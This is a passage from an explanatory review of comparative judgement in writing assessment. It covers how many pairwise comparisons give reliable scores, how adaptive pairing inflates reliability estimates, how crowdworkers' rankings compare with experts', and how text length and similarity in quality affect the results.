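Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma studied how many comparisons it takes before SSR itself is trustworthy. Nobody knows the true scores of real essays, so in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) they simulated sets of 20, 30, 50 and 100 texts with known scores. The variance of the true scores ranged from 0, where all the texts were equally good, to 3. They paired the texts at random, refitted the model after every comparison and repeated each simulation 100 times. This let them compare SSR with the true reliability, the squared correlation between fitted and true scores.

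Crompvoets and colleagues base their recommendation of 41 comparisons per text on the hardest case they considered for it, with 20 texts and a true variance of only 0.5. With 41 comparisons, SSR was unlikely to fall more than 0.10 below the true reliability. Reducing that margin to 0.05 took 72 comparisons, and reducing it to 0.01 took more than 200. Other combinations of set size and variance needed as few as 15 comparisons for the 0.10 margin. Crompvoets and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be reliable enough well before 41 comparisons, but SSR would not be a safe way to check.

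Their simulations with equally good texts support caution. SSR should be 0 for such texts because they don't differ in quality. But with 30 texts, SSR overestimated the true reliability until each text had been compared about 25 times.

Kinnear and colleagues recommend ten times as many comparisons as texts, which works out to 20 comparisons per text. They also recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.80 instead of the usual 0.70. To support this higher threshold, they split each panel in two and checked whether the SSR of one half predicted the correlation between the halves. When SSR was above 0.80, the correlation was above 0.70 in 32 of 35 datasets. But most of these datasets had an SSR above 0.85. Among the nine with an SSR between 0.80 and 0.85, only seven had a correlation above 0.70. Nine datasets is a small sample, but an SSR of 0.81 is less reassuring than the overall rate of 91%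 suggests.

| Recommendation | Comparisons per text | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues (2019) | 10–14 | SSR of 0.70 |
| Verhavert and colleagues (2019) | 26–37 | SSR of 0.90 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | 41 | An accurate SSR, whatever its value |
| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | SSR of 0.80, usually with SHR of 0.70 |

The recommendations conflict less than they appear to. Kinnear and colleagues' figure of 20 comparisons for an SSR of 0.80 falls between the figures Verhavert and colleagues give for 0.70 and 0.90, although Kinnear and colleagues call their recommendation more lenient than earlier advice. The figure of 41 is for a different question and is based on a deliberately unfavourable assumption about the texts.

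For a new kind of material, Kinnear and colleagues advise collecting enough data to report split-half reliability (SHR) as well. They describe the amount both as 20 comparisons per text and as 20 times the number of texts, which would be 40 per text because each comparison involves two texts. The larger figure makes more sense, since each half of the panel would then have the 20 comparisons per text they recommend for a whole study. The larger figure is probably also appropriate for non-experts comparing long texts.

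Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, report that experienced examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare two school essays of about 500 words each. Each comparison counts towards two essays, so at that speed 20 comparisons per essay would take 35 minutes per essay, or 58 hours for a set of 100. The exercises they studied used about 14 comparisons per essay and took roughly as long as having three examiners mark every essay, but the scores predicted students' other English results only about as well as the average of two examiners' marks. Marking may therefore be a better use of trained markers' time. This could easily be different for non-experts, who may not be able to apply a mark scheme.

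### Why the spread of quality matters

SSR is a property of a set of texts as well as of the people who judge them. Suppose the mean squared standard error is 0.2. If the fitted scores have a variance of 4.0, SSR is 3.8 / 4.0 = 0.95. If the same judges compare a more uniform set and the scores have a variance of 1.0, SSR is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.80. The judges are no less careful and the scores are no less precise, but the differences that they have to detect are smaller. (In practice the errors would also shrink a little, because close pairs are more informative, so the second set would have to be even more uniform to bring SSR down to 0.80.)

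A rough calculation shows how much the spread of true scores affects the number of comparisons needed. It assumes that texts are paired at random, judges are interchangeable, and true scores, measured in Bradley-Terry units, are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Comparisons per text for reliability of 0.70 | For 0.80 | For 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24 | 40 | 90 |
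| 1.0 | 14 | 24 | 50 |
| 1.4 | 10 | 16 | 35 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 12 | 25 |

Real assessments seem to fall mostly in the middle rows. Verhavert and colleagues found that an SSR of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons, which corresponds to a standard deviation between 1.0 and 1.4. They found that an SSR of 0.90 took 26 to 37, which corresponds to a standard deviation between 1.4 and 2.0. Crompvoets and colleagues used 1.26 as a realistic value, based on a set of 135 argumentative essays by secondary-school students. At 1.26, a reliability of 0.80 would take about 18 comparisons per text, close to the 20 that Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

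Less consistent judges also produce a narrower spread of scores, so the number of comparisons needed depends on the panel too. If teachers give a set of essays a standard deviation of 1.4 and non-experts give the same set 0.7, the non-experts will need 40 comparisons per text where the teachers needed 16. This may partly explain why novices in the 2019 meta-analysis were less likely to reach a plateau. A researcher who pilots a study with experts, or on an unusually varied set of texts, may therefore need more comparisons per text in the main study than in the pilot.

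Extra comparisons help less when people want different things. Kinnear and colleagues found three datasets with more than 100 comparisons per item and an SSR still below 0.80. In all three, ordinary consumers were comparing cold-brew coffee, ice cream or pizza. When tastes differ this much, the average preferences for the items are close together, so separating them takes a very large number of comparisons.

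Across the 64 non-adaptive datasets, the number of comparisons accounts for 28% of the variation in SSR. On the fitted line, datasets with twice as many comparisons have an SSR only about 0.02 higher, whereas the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that doubling the comparisons would raise an SSR of 0.70 to 0.82. The line is a poor guide to what would happen if one study doubled its own data, because the studies used different materials and judges, and many already had an SSR near the maximum.

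### Adaptive pairing

Adaptive pairing uses earlier results to avoid lopsided comparisons, which give little information. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early system developed at Goldsmiths, University of London. The system paired texts at random in the first round, then paired texts with the same number of wins for the next three, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From then on, it fitted a model after every round and looked for pairs about 0.67 units apart, where the better text should win two times in three. Such a pair gives almost 90% as much information as an even match.

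Reliability looked very high in early trials. In the Goldsmiths trial, 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios and obtained a reliability of 0.95 after 17 rounds. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 after 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could produce an SSR above 0.80 from random data, so a scale could look reliable even if judges chose at random in every comparison.

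Suppose a coin toss decides every comparison. After one round, half the texts have a win and half have a loss. If the second round pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, the only comparisons linking the two groups are those from the first round, all of which the winners won. The model therefore estimates an enormous gap between two groups that differ only in luck. Later rounds pair some texts across the groups, which narrows the gap. But a lucky text still meets mostly other lucky texts, and winning half of those comparisons is consistent with a high score. Random pairing would soon match it with ordinary texts, and its score would fall. Adaptive pairing keeps the fitted scores too far apart, and the closely matched pairs keep the estimated errors small, so SSR is high.

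Real data show the same inflation. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, compared adaptive and random pairing on essays from the GCSE, which students in England take at 16. According to Benton and Gallacher, the study used 150 essays of about 500 words, each written as a diary entry or blog. Eighteen experienced examiners made adaptive comparisons, about 14.4 per essay, and another 16 made random ones, about 13.4 per essay. SSR was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing.

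If the adaptive scores really had been that much more reliable, they should have predicted students' other results better, because random error weakens correlations. Going from a reliability of 0.72 to 0.97 should raise every correlation with an outside measure by about 16%. Benton and Gallacher found the opposite:

| Outside measure | Correlation with adaptive scores | Correlation with random-pairing scores |
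|---|---|---|
| English Language coursework marks (128 students) | 0.512 | 0.572 |
| English Literature GCSE (121 students) | 0.578 | 0.611 |

With so few students, the differences are too small to show that random pairing was better, but they are large enough that the 0.97 is not credible. Vitello and Bramley also had judges compare every possible pair within a subset of the essays, so that earlier results could not affect which essays were paired. This lowered the estimate for the adaptive scale to a little over 0.80. That is higher than 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have helped somewhat, though the two exercises used different examiners.

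The developers had meanwhile run into the problem themselves. According to Kimbell, they asked two teams of judges to rank the same essays on the theory of knowledge for the International Baccalaureate. SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. (Two similar tests with mathematics had gone much better, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and an SSR of around 0.90.)

Rangel-Smith and Lynch then simulated the system with 100 texts. They found that SSR was inflated mainly in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent, as inexperienced judges tend to be. With highly discriminating judges, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing. They recommended keeping paired texts at least 1.5 to 2.5 units apart and ignoring SSR until there had been at least 15 rounds with a 1.5-unit gap or 12 with a 2.5-unit gap. The company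 that now owns the system has adopted these changes. Kimbell reports that Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile.

A comparison between texts 1.5 units apart provides 0.15 units of information, and one between texts 2.5 units apart provides only 0.07. A random pair provides about 0.12 on average if the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic. Pairing texts 1.5 units apart is therefore only moderately more informative than random pairing, and pairing texts 2.5 units apart is less informative. Adaptive pairing needed far fewer comparisons in the simulations because they assumed judges so discriminating that the standard deviation was 6.6, far outside the typical range of 1.5 to 3.5. Non-experts are the least likely to produce such a spread,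 and adaptive pairing inflates SSR most when judges are inconsistent, so random pairing is the safer choice for them.

In recent work, Jayasinghe and colleagues use their Bayesian model to decide which pair would be most useful to compare next. One of their rules chooses the pair whose result is most uncertain. Three others score each candidate pair by the estimated effect of each possible result on the whole ranking, weighted by that result's probability. In simulations with little or moderate noise, the simpler uncertainty rule recovered the ranking best. With the most noise, a rule designed to increase the separation between texts did better.

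They also propose replacing SSR with posterior separation reliability, which compares the spread of the estimated scores with the uncertainty that remains about them. The model's prior assumption about the spread of scores should make the coin-toss problem less severe, because it makes the model less likely to infer an enormous gap from one round of lucky wins. In the simulations, the new measure rose as the rankings became more accurate. But the simulated judges all chose according to one underlying scale, plus noise. Real panels can disagree about the scale itself, as with the essays on the theory of knowledge, so a test with two separate human panels would be more convincing.

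### Separation and validity

Scores can have a high SSR without measuring the right quality. But reliability limits validity, because the correlation between a set of scores and a perfect measure of the same quality should be no higher than the square root of the reliability. Benton and Gallacher use this to check the random-pairing scores for the GCSE essays. Seventeen other examiners had marked every essay, and their average mark is about as good a measure of what the exam rewards as anyone is likely to get. The SSR was 0.72, so the scores' correlation with the average mark should have been at most 0.85, and it was 0.80. The comparisons therefore measured nearly the same thing as the marks, as one would expect from judges who were experienced markers of that exam.

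By the same calculation, Steedle and Ferrara's more reliable scores for American high-school essays could have correlated with rubric marks at up to 0.94, but the actual correlation was 0.66. Errors in the rubric marks could explain part of the gap, but SSR can't be used to work out how much. Of these two scales, the one with the lower SSR agreed more closely with the marks it was checked against.

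## Do non-experts rank essays as experts do?

Non-experts can rank essays in nearly the same order as experts when the essays vary widely in quality. In the closest direct test, crowdworkers' ranking of essays correlated at 0.90 with linguists' ranking of the same essays. In a larger study, crowdworkers' scores correlated at only 0.40 with experts' marks. Random error and differences between the essays could explain much of that gap. Neither result settles whether the two groups look for the same things in an essay.

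### Crowdworkers in place of linguists

Linguists who study learners' English need to know how good each text is, but expert marking is slow and expensive. The International Corpus of Learner English, for instance, contains more than 9,000 texts without reliable grades. Paquot, Rubin and Vandeweerd (2022), in *Crowdsourced Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, therefore asked volunteers from the applied-linguistics community to compare 50 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Forty-three people took part, including experienced graders and students. Graders for ETS, which runs the TOEFL, had already rated each essay low, medium or high.

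In *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot (2025) repeated the exercise with judges from Prolific. They kept the same essays, software, adaptive pairing and question ("Which text was written by the more advanced speaker of English?"). They recruited native speakers of English who had passed attention checks in an earlier survey, but did not require teaching or marking experience. Forty people took part, and three turned out to have a different first language. The other 37 made ten comparisons each, 370 in total, or 14.8 per essay.

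| | Linguists (2022) | Crowdworkers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Had graded learners' writing | 70% | 27.5% |
| Had training in assessing writing | over 50% | 7.5% |
| SSR | 0.937 | 0.944 |
| Variation in rank explained by the ETS grades (adjusted R²) | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The crowdworkers had much less experience than the linguists but did as well on both measures. (Thwaites and colleagues also give an SSR of 0.95 for the linguists, which makes no practical difference.) The crowdworkers didn't need more comparisons either, since SSR stopped rising appreciably after 14 rounds in both studies. In the 2019 meta-analysis, however, novices generally needed more comparisons than experts to reach the same reliability.

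The two rankings correlated at 0.90. An essay's position differed by five places on average and by 15 at most. Two unrelated rankings of 50 essays would differ by about 17 places on average, so five is a close match. Still, eight essays were ranked ten or more places apart. Either panel could sort these essays into broad bands, but one panel alone is not reliable enough to separate the 20th essay from the 28th.

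The correlation of 0.90 is better evidence than the SSR of 0.944. Both studies used adaptive pairing, which inflates SSR, as Thwaites and colleagues acknowledge. But an essay that was lucky with one panel was no more likely to be lucky with the other, so luck can't explain the panels' agreement. With only 50 essays, a 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.83 to 0.94, and even the lower end is high.

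Agreement with the ETS grades was weaker. The crowdworkers gave the low essays an average rank of 11, the medium essays 22 and the high essays 38, counting from the weakest essay. The adjusted R² was 0.53 for the crowdworkers and 0.50 for the linguists, compared with about 0.87 for a ranking that never put an essay above one with a higher grade.

Some of the mismatch in both studies came from the same two "low" essays, which both panels placed well above where their grades would suggest. One was coherent and used sophisticated vocabulary but had many spelling and grammar errors. Perhaps both panels were more forgiving of such errors than the ETS graders, but two essays are far too few to establish this, as Thwaites and colleagues point out.

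The crowdworkers' comparisons took about 12 hours to collect and cost £336, or about 91p each. The linguists were unpaid but took around three months. Another project paid €450 to have 50 essays marked three times against a rubric, which also took about three months once the researchers had recruited and trained the graders. The crowdworkers were much faster than the rubric graders but only slightly cheaper.

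The essays ranged from beginner to advanced, which limits how far the result applies. Some comparisons paired an elementary learner's essay with one by a nearly fluent writer, and almost any fluent reader could get these right. Thwaites and colleagues expect crowdworkers to do less well when the essays are more alike.

The other limitation is that these judges may have known more than one would expect of non-experts. Some had marked learners' writing before, and all were native speakers, whereas some of the linguists had learned English as a second language. Thwaites and colleagues didn't record the judges' education, but they report that about 60% of Prolific users with English as a first language have at least a bachelor's degree. They suggest that education may matter as much as being a native speaker, because judging an argumentative essay requires familiarity with a kind of language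 that people mostly learn in school and university.

### A correlation of only 0.40

*Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings* (Crossley, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much weaker match between experts and non-experts. Experts gave each of 400 essays one overall mark using a holistic rubric, and non-expert crowdworkers compared the same essays in pairs. The crowdworkers' scores correlated at 0.397 with the experts' marks. Their individual choices agreed with the crowdworkers' overall ranking 67.9% of the time.

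This 0.397 is not directly comparable to the 0.90 from the TOEFL essays, because it measures agreement between paired comparisons and rubric marks, while the 0.90 measures agreement between two panels' paired comparisons. The closest equivalent for the TOEFL essays is the match with the ETS grades, where the R² of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73. The gap between 0.73 and 0.40 is still too large to be explained by chance in the choice of essays.

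Random error in the scores is one possible explanation. It weakens the correlation between any two measures, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

The true correlation between crowdworkers' scores and experts' marks is the one that would appear if neither contained random error. If it is 0.70, and the reliability is 0.50 for the crowdworkers' scores and 0.80 for the experts' marks, the observed correlation will be 0.70 × √(0.50 × 0.80), or about 0.44. The crowdworkers would appear to agree only modestly with the experts, even though their views of quality were fairly close.

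The same formula can work backwards. If the experts' marks had a reliability of 0.80, the true correlation behind an observed 0.397 would depend on the reliability of the crowdworkers' scores as follows:

| Reliability of the crowdworkers' scores | True correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |

The 67.9% alignment roughly indicates which row applies. If essays were paired at random, it would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.75 Bradley-Terry units, which is a narrow spread. With ten comparisons per essay, the reliability would then be only about 0.53 and the true correlation about 0.6. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 would take about 21 comparisons per essay, and the true correlation would then be a little over 0.5. These reliabilities are probably somewhat too high, because each choice helped determine the ranking it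 was compared with, which raises the alignment.

Random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For random error alone to lower the correlation from 0.73 to 0.397, the reliability of the crowdworkers' scores would have to be below 0.3, assuming that the expert marks were equally reliable in both studies. But Crossley and colleagues predicted 30–35% of the variance in both sets of scores from linguistic features of the essays. Such features can't predict random error, so the reliability was at least about 0.3, unless their models fitted chance patterns in the data.

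The range of essay quality could account for much of the rest. If the TOEFL essays had varied only half as much in quality, with the same amount of disagreement about each one, the correlation would have been about 0.47 instead of 0.73. A somewhat narrower range and a moderate amount of random error would together be enough to produce a correlation of 0.40.

The task may also matter. Thwaites and colleagues asked which writer was the more advanced speaker of English, and an educated native speaker can often tell from a few sentences. Crossley and colleagues were interested in the quality of the writing, which also depends on qualities such as structure and argument. Experts probably have a greater advantage over non-experts in judging these.

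Crossley and colleagues found that similar linguistic features predicted the experts' and the crowdworkers' scores, and they regard this as evidence that the two groups judge alike. But the groups may agree mainly about qualities that a computer can measure, and hardly at all about other qualities. If both models made the same predictions and each explained 30–35% of the variance, the features alone would produce a correlation of 0.30–0.35 between the two sets of scores, which is most of the 0.397. This explanation is only a possibility, because random error would also weaken any agreement about other qualities, but it would be worth testing.

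### Novices and trained raters

*Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment* (Sims, Cox and colleagues, 2020) provides the cleanest comparison of novices with experts. (MFRM is a statistical model that adjusts marks for how severe each rater is.) Two groups of eight people judged the same 60 essays by learners of English. Each group contained four novices (undergraduates minoring in English teaching) and four trained raters with two to seven years of experience. Other experts had already marked the essays against a rubric.

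| | Novices | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| SSR | 0.89–0.91 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Correlation with the earlier marks | 0.90–0.92 | 0.94 |

The novices had slightly lower reliability and slightly lower correlations, and lower reliability itself reduces correlations (attenuation). A fall in reliability from 0.93 to 0.90 would by itself lower a correlation of 0.94 to about 0.92, the top of the novices' range. Random error could therefore account for most of the novices' small disadvantage, and more comparisons would reduce that error.

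The pairs were chosen at random, so adaptive pairing did not inflate these figures. But these essays, like the TOEFL ones, covered a very broad range of ability, and the novices were not typical non-experts. With only four novices in each group, SSR is also weak evidence of whether another four would produce the same ranking.

*Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements* (Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, 2025) reports a larger difference between experienced and inexperienced judges. In Austria, 27 teachers judged 300 short English texts by pupils in their eighth year of school, and the four with little experience of either teaching or rating were less reliable than the others. Four people are too few to support a general conclusion, and even these four were teachers.

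### What judges attend to

Correlations with expert marks show whether non-experts reach similar results, but not why. Researchers have mostly tried to find out why by asking judges to explain their choices. They check whether the reasons are relevant to the quality being assessed (construct relevance) and whether together they cover enough of it (construct representation). A judge who mentions only spelling gives relevant reasons but leaves out most of what makes an essay good.

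In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025) had crowdworkers, volunteers from the linguistic community and trained raters compare the same 25 argumentative essays by learners of English and leave a comment after each decision. The researchers concluded that the three groups' scales differed in how valid they were as assessments of the essays.

In an early summary of this work, Thwaites and colleagues reported that the trained raters' comments were more specific and covered a broader range of relevant features than those of crowdworkers and linguists. The crowdworkers' and linguists' comments were still relevant and covered an acceptable range. This suggests that crowdworkers use sensible criteria to make their choices, but fewer of them than trained raters do.

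Comments are imperfect evidence, though. The experiment with swapped chatbot answers showed that people can fluently justify a choice they never made. Trained raters have also spent years learning the vocabulary of rubrics, so they may write more specific comments even when they notice the same things as untrained raters. A crowdworker who writes "this one flows better" could be responding to the same paragraph structure that a trained rater would name.

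A better check is to compare what judges say they value with the features that predict their choices. Vandeweerd, Thwaites and Paquot did this in a 2024 conference presentation and found further evidence that crowdworkers base their decisions on relevant criteria. The study of TOEFL essays also contains a hint that judges' stated values are linked to their choices. Two of its 37 crowdworkers made choices that fitted the overall scale unusually poorly. In the earlier survey, both had given slightly more importance than the others to how a text works as a whole and slightly less to grammatical accuracy.

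Think-aloud studies, in which judges describe their reasoning as they read, avoid some of the problems with comments written afterwards. Sickinger and colleagues used this method with eight of the Austrian teachers and found that they relied on relevant criteria. The study excluded the four inexperienced teachers because they had been less reliable. This was reasonable for a study of how well the method can work, but those four teachers' reasoning would have been the most useful for understanding non-experts.

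### Experts with different priorities

Experts don't all look for the same things either. In *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues (2018) found that 93.5% of teachers' comments when comparing argumentative essays concerned relevant features such as argument, organisation and the conventions of language. In *Validity of comparative judgment scores*, Lesterhuis, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) found that judges differed in what they considered next. Some paid more attention to language, for instance, and others to the use of sources.

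Lesterhuis and colleagues regard this variety in judges' priorities as an advantage. In a paired comparison, each judge tends to choose based on the most noticeable differences between the two texts, so no single judge considers everything. A varied panel is more likely to cover all the aspects of quality, and its combined scores then reflect more of them than any one judge's choices do.

This argument also shows that a crowd might lack variety in what its members notice about a text. That is the variety that matters here, even if the crowd is more varied than a group of teachers in age, occupation and taste. Suppose a fifth of a panel of teachers pay close attention to whether an essay uses its sources well. Good use of sources will then raise an essay's score a little. If hardly anyone in a panel of non-experts knows how to check this, good use of sources will have almost no effect on the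 scores they give, and a larger panel of the same kind won't change that.

Schoonen, Vergeer and Eiting (1997), as reported by Thwaites and colleagues, found that lay readers judged the content of second-language writing as reliably as experts did, but could be less reliable in judging the use of language. This is perhaps surprising, since language errors seem easier to spot than weak content. Lay readers may notice the errors but disagree about how much they matter.

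Advocates of comparative judgement often argue that its scores are valid because they reflect the collective view of expert judges. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) questions this argument even for experts. The argument doesn't apply to non-experts, so researchers who use them need separate evidence that the crowd's collective view is the one they want to measure.

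### Equal reliability without equal validity

Consistent judges can still measure the wrong thing, and an experiment on written arguments shows how far agreement and accuracy can diverge. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, novices and experts chose the better-reasoned of two arguments, and the researchers knew which argument supported the more accurate solution to the problem. The results were as follows:

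| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | 70.6% | 81.0% |
| Chose the argument for the more accurate solution | 62.2% | 74.4% |

If judges shared only some ability to spot the more accurate solution, the novices' 70.6% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 82%, by the formula given earlier. They were right only 62.2% of the time. The experts' agreement implied an accuracy of 89%, but their actual accuracy was 74.4%. Judges in both groups must have been agreeing about something besides accuracy. That may be reasonable, since a well-reasoned argument can support a slightly worse solution. But estimating accuracy from the agreement rate would have greatly overstated it, especially for the novices.

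The shared preferences also limit what a larger panel can achieve. If novices made independent errors and every pair were equally hard, a majority of seven would be right about 75% of the time, matching a single expert. But when novices share a mistaken preference, most of the seven will make the same mistake. The gap between novices and experts also depended on the criterion. Both groups could often tell which argument came from the larger team. At best, novices were right 82% of the time and experts 85%.

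A high correlation with experts is stronger evidence of validity than agreement within the crowd, but it can also hide a difference in criteria. Suppose that an essay's quality depends equally on its language and its argument. Experts consider both, while a crowd considers only the language. Even without any random error, how closely the crowd's scores match the experts' depends on whether the writers with the best language also have the best arguments:

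| Correlation between language and argument | Correlation between the crowd's and the experts' scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 |

In a set of essays that runs from beginner to advanced, good language and good argument are likely to go together, because beginners can't express a complicated argument in English. With the reliabilities that Thwaites and colleagues reported for the two panels of the TOEFL study, random error would lower the 0.95 in the last row to about 0.89, almost the same as the correlation of 0.90 that they found. The crowdworkers' comments suggest that they did consider argument, but the correlation alone could not have shown this. Among essays by writers with similar command of English, language would be a much poorer guide to argument, and the same crowd could rank the essays quite differently from the experts.

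## What happens when the texts are long or close in quality?

Texts that are close in quality take more comparisons to rank. The effect of length is less clear, because longer texts tempt judges to skim but also give them more evidence. The main studies of long texts used experts or carefully trained graduates as judges, so it is largely unknown how well ordinary crowdworkers would compare two 5,000-word reports.

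### Longer essays by more similar writers

The TOEFL essays that crowdworkers and linguists ranked similarly varied widely in quality and averaged only 272 words. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* tested the method on two sets of essays from the International Corpus of Learner English that were about twice as long and had a narrower range of ability. Nearly all of them fell between B1+ and C1 on the European scale of language proficiency, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery).

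| | Essays on one topic | Essays on five topics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of essays | 48 | 50 |
| Average length | 569 words | 610 words |
| Range of ability | B1+ to C1 | B1+ to C2 |
| Judges | 69 | 65 |
| Final SSR | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Comparisons per text to reach 0.70 | 18 | 13 |
| Comparisons per text to reach 0.80 | 25 | 20 |
| Rank correlation with rubric marks | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The judges were volunteers from the applied-linguistics community, and the second study also included some final-year students of English teaching. Most judges had a master's degree or doctorate, and at least 65% in each study had training in evaluating writing. But about a third had never examined second-language writing, so not all were experts.

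An SSR of 0.82 is respectable, but it took many comparisons. The novices and trained raters in the study by Sims and colleagues reached about 0.90 with 11 comparisons per text. With the same number, the longer essays on one topic would have had a reliability of only about 0.65, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

The researchers describe 0.82 as a plateau because SSR in the first study rose by less than 0.01 between 27 and 29 comparisons per text. This is weak evidence, since the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a rise of only about 0.01 from two extra comparisons even if reliability is still improving normally. Doubling the number of comparisons might well have raised SSR to about 0.90.

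The correlations with rubric marks were also lower than the 0.90 or more that Sims and colleagues found. Three experienced raters had marked each essay, and their combined marks had a reliability of 0.94. With reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.94, random error alone would limit the correlation to about 0.88. Correcting for this error raises the observed correlation from 0.67 to about 0.76, so random error explains some but not most of the mismatch.

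In the first study, the judges clearly separated the weaker half of the range from the stronger half but barely distinguished between the levels within each half. Counting from the weakest, the average rank was 15 for essays marked B1+ and 14 for essays marked B2. The averages for B2+ and C1 were 31 and 38, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Mixing topics did no visible harm, although raters in other research have marked some essay topics more severely than others. The essays on five topics needed slightly fewer comparisons, but they also covered a slightly wider range of ability, which makes ranking easier and could have hidden a small harm from mixing topics. They were all argumentative, so the result may not apply to a mixture of genres such as stories and reports.

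### Length or closeness?

These essays were both longer than the earlier ones and closer in quality, so the study can't show which difference made them harder to rank. Separating the two effects would require long essays that vary widely in quality, or short essays that are close in quality. The researchers couldn't assemble the long, varied set because the corpus contains too few essays by weaker writers. Another option would be to have one group of judges compare the full essays and another group compare only the first 250 words of each.

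Closeness in quality, rather than length, could account for nearly all of the difference, since SSR depends on how much the texts vary in quality. If the true scores of a set of essays with a reliability of 0.90 varied only half as much, their variance would be a quarter as large. With the same measurement error, the reliability would fall to about 0.69, close to the 0.65 estimated for the longer essays after 11 comparisons.

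The evidence on closeness in quality is more direct. In *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment* (2017), Van Daal and colleagues suggest that judges find a comparison more complex when the two pieces of work are similar in quality. According to *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, Gijsen and colleagues (2021) found signs of this complexity in judges' eye movements as they compared argumentative texts, and linked it to less accurate decisions.

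Comparisons can be hard for reasons other than similarity. *Digging into the task difficulty of comparative judgement*, a Belgian research project, notes that difficulty also differs between judges, and is investigating the role of "low alignability". Two texts are hard to align when they have different strengths. If two essays differ only in organisation, the judge just has to decide which is better organised. If one has the better argument and the other the better evidence, the judge also has to decide which matters more. This problem is probably more common with long texts, because they can differ in more ways.

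The evidence that length itself makes comparisons less reliable is much weaker. Longer texts might tire judges and make them choose carelessly, but fatigue is unlikely to explain the results for the longer essays, because those judges made only about nine comparisons each, or roughly 35 minutes of reading. A longer text also contains more evidence of its quality, and a judge who reads all of it may be less swayed by one good paragraph. Few researchers have tested the effect of length systematically.

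### The cost of reading

Longer texts take longer to compare. GCSE examiners took 3.5 minutes over a pair of 500-word essays, or just under 300 words a minute. Benton and Gallacher note that this is close to the typical speed of a good reader on screen, which suggests that the examiners read most of each essay and decided quickly.

At 300 words a minute, a pair of 5,000-word reports would take about 33 minutes to read. Ranking 100 such reports, with each report compared 20 times, would take about 560 hours, compared with 58 hours for the GCSE essays. If judges earned £12 an hour, each comparison would cost about £6.70, whereas the crowdworkers' comparisons of TOEFL essays cost 91p each.

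This estimate could be too high or too low. Judges who meet the same report several times may remember it and not need to reread it in full, but judges who check facts or follow up citations will need longer.

The experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three AI-written research reports. At that rate, a pair would take about 30 to 33 minutes, in line with the estimate for 5,000-word reports. When the experts also had to flag irrelevant passages and check whether sources supported the claims, three reports took 90 minutes.

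### What skimming does to the labels

Someone paid for each comparison has a reason not to spend half an hour on it, and even experienced examiners are tempted to read less than the whole text. Walland (2022), in *Judges’ views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, interviewed 15 GCSE English examiners after each had compared 100 pairs of essays. One said they could sometimes decide after the first paragraph or two and seldom had to read a whole essay. This examiner periodically spent a few more minutes rechecking a pair and always reached the same decision, which is only mildly reassuring because they already knew their first answer. Others worried that they were deciding too fast and giving too much weight to the opening paragraphs. Some, by contrast, needed to read the essays several times.

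A rough model shows what skimming could do to longer texts. Suppose a report has ten sections and its quality is the average of theirs. A judge reads only one section of each report but judges that section perfectly. How often the judge picks the better report depends on how closely the quality of one section tracks the quality of another:

| Correlation between sections | Judge picks the better report |
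|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 86% |

A short essay by one student is probably fairly even in quality, so reading part of it may be enough to judge it. An AI-written report might have a fluent introduction and a poor analysis on page eight, so reading only part of it could be much less informative.

It also matters whether judges skim the same part. With a correlation of 0.5, two judges who both read only the introductions would agree on every pair but be right only 77% of the time, and adding more such judges would not help. If each judge read a section chosen at random, two judges would agree on only about 70% of pairs, but as more judges were added, the panel would cover the whole report and its combined ranking would become accurate. Skimming can therefore raise agreement while lowering validity. Most skimmers probably look at the same things, such as the opening, the headings,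 the conclusion and the overall length.

Checks on judging time catch only the most extreme skimming. In the study of longer essays, the researchers treated an average of less than 20 seconds per comparison as a warning sign. Reading both essays in 20 seconds would require a speed of over 3,000 words a minute. A judge who took one minute would pass the check, but one minute is far too short to read both essays, which total more than 1,100 words.

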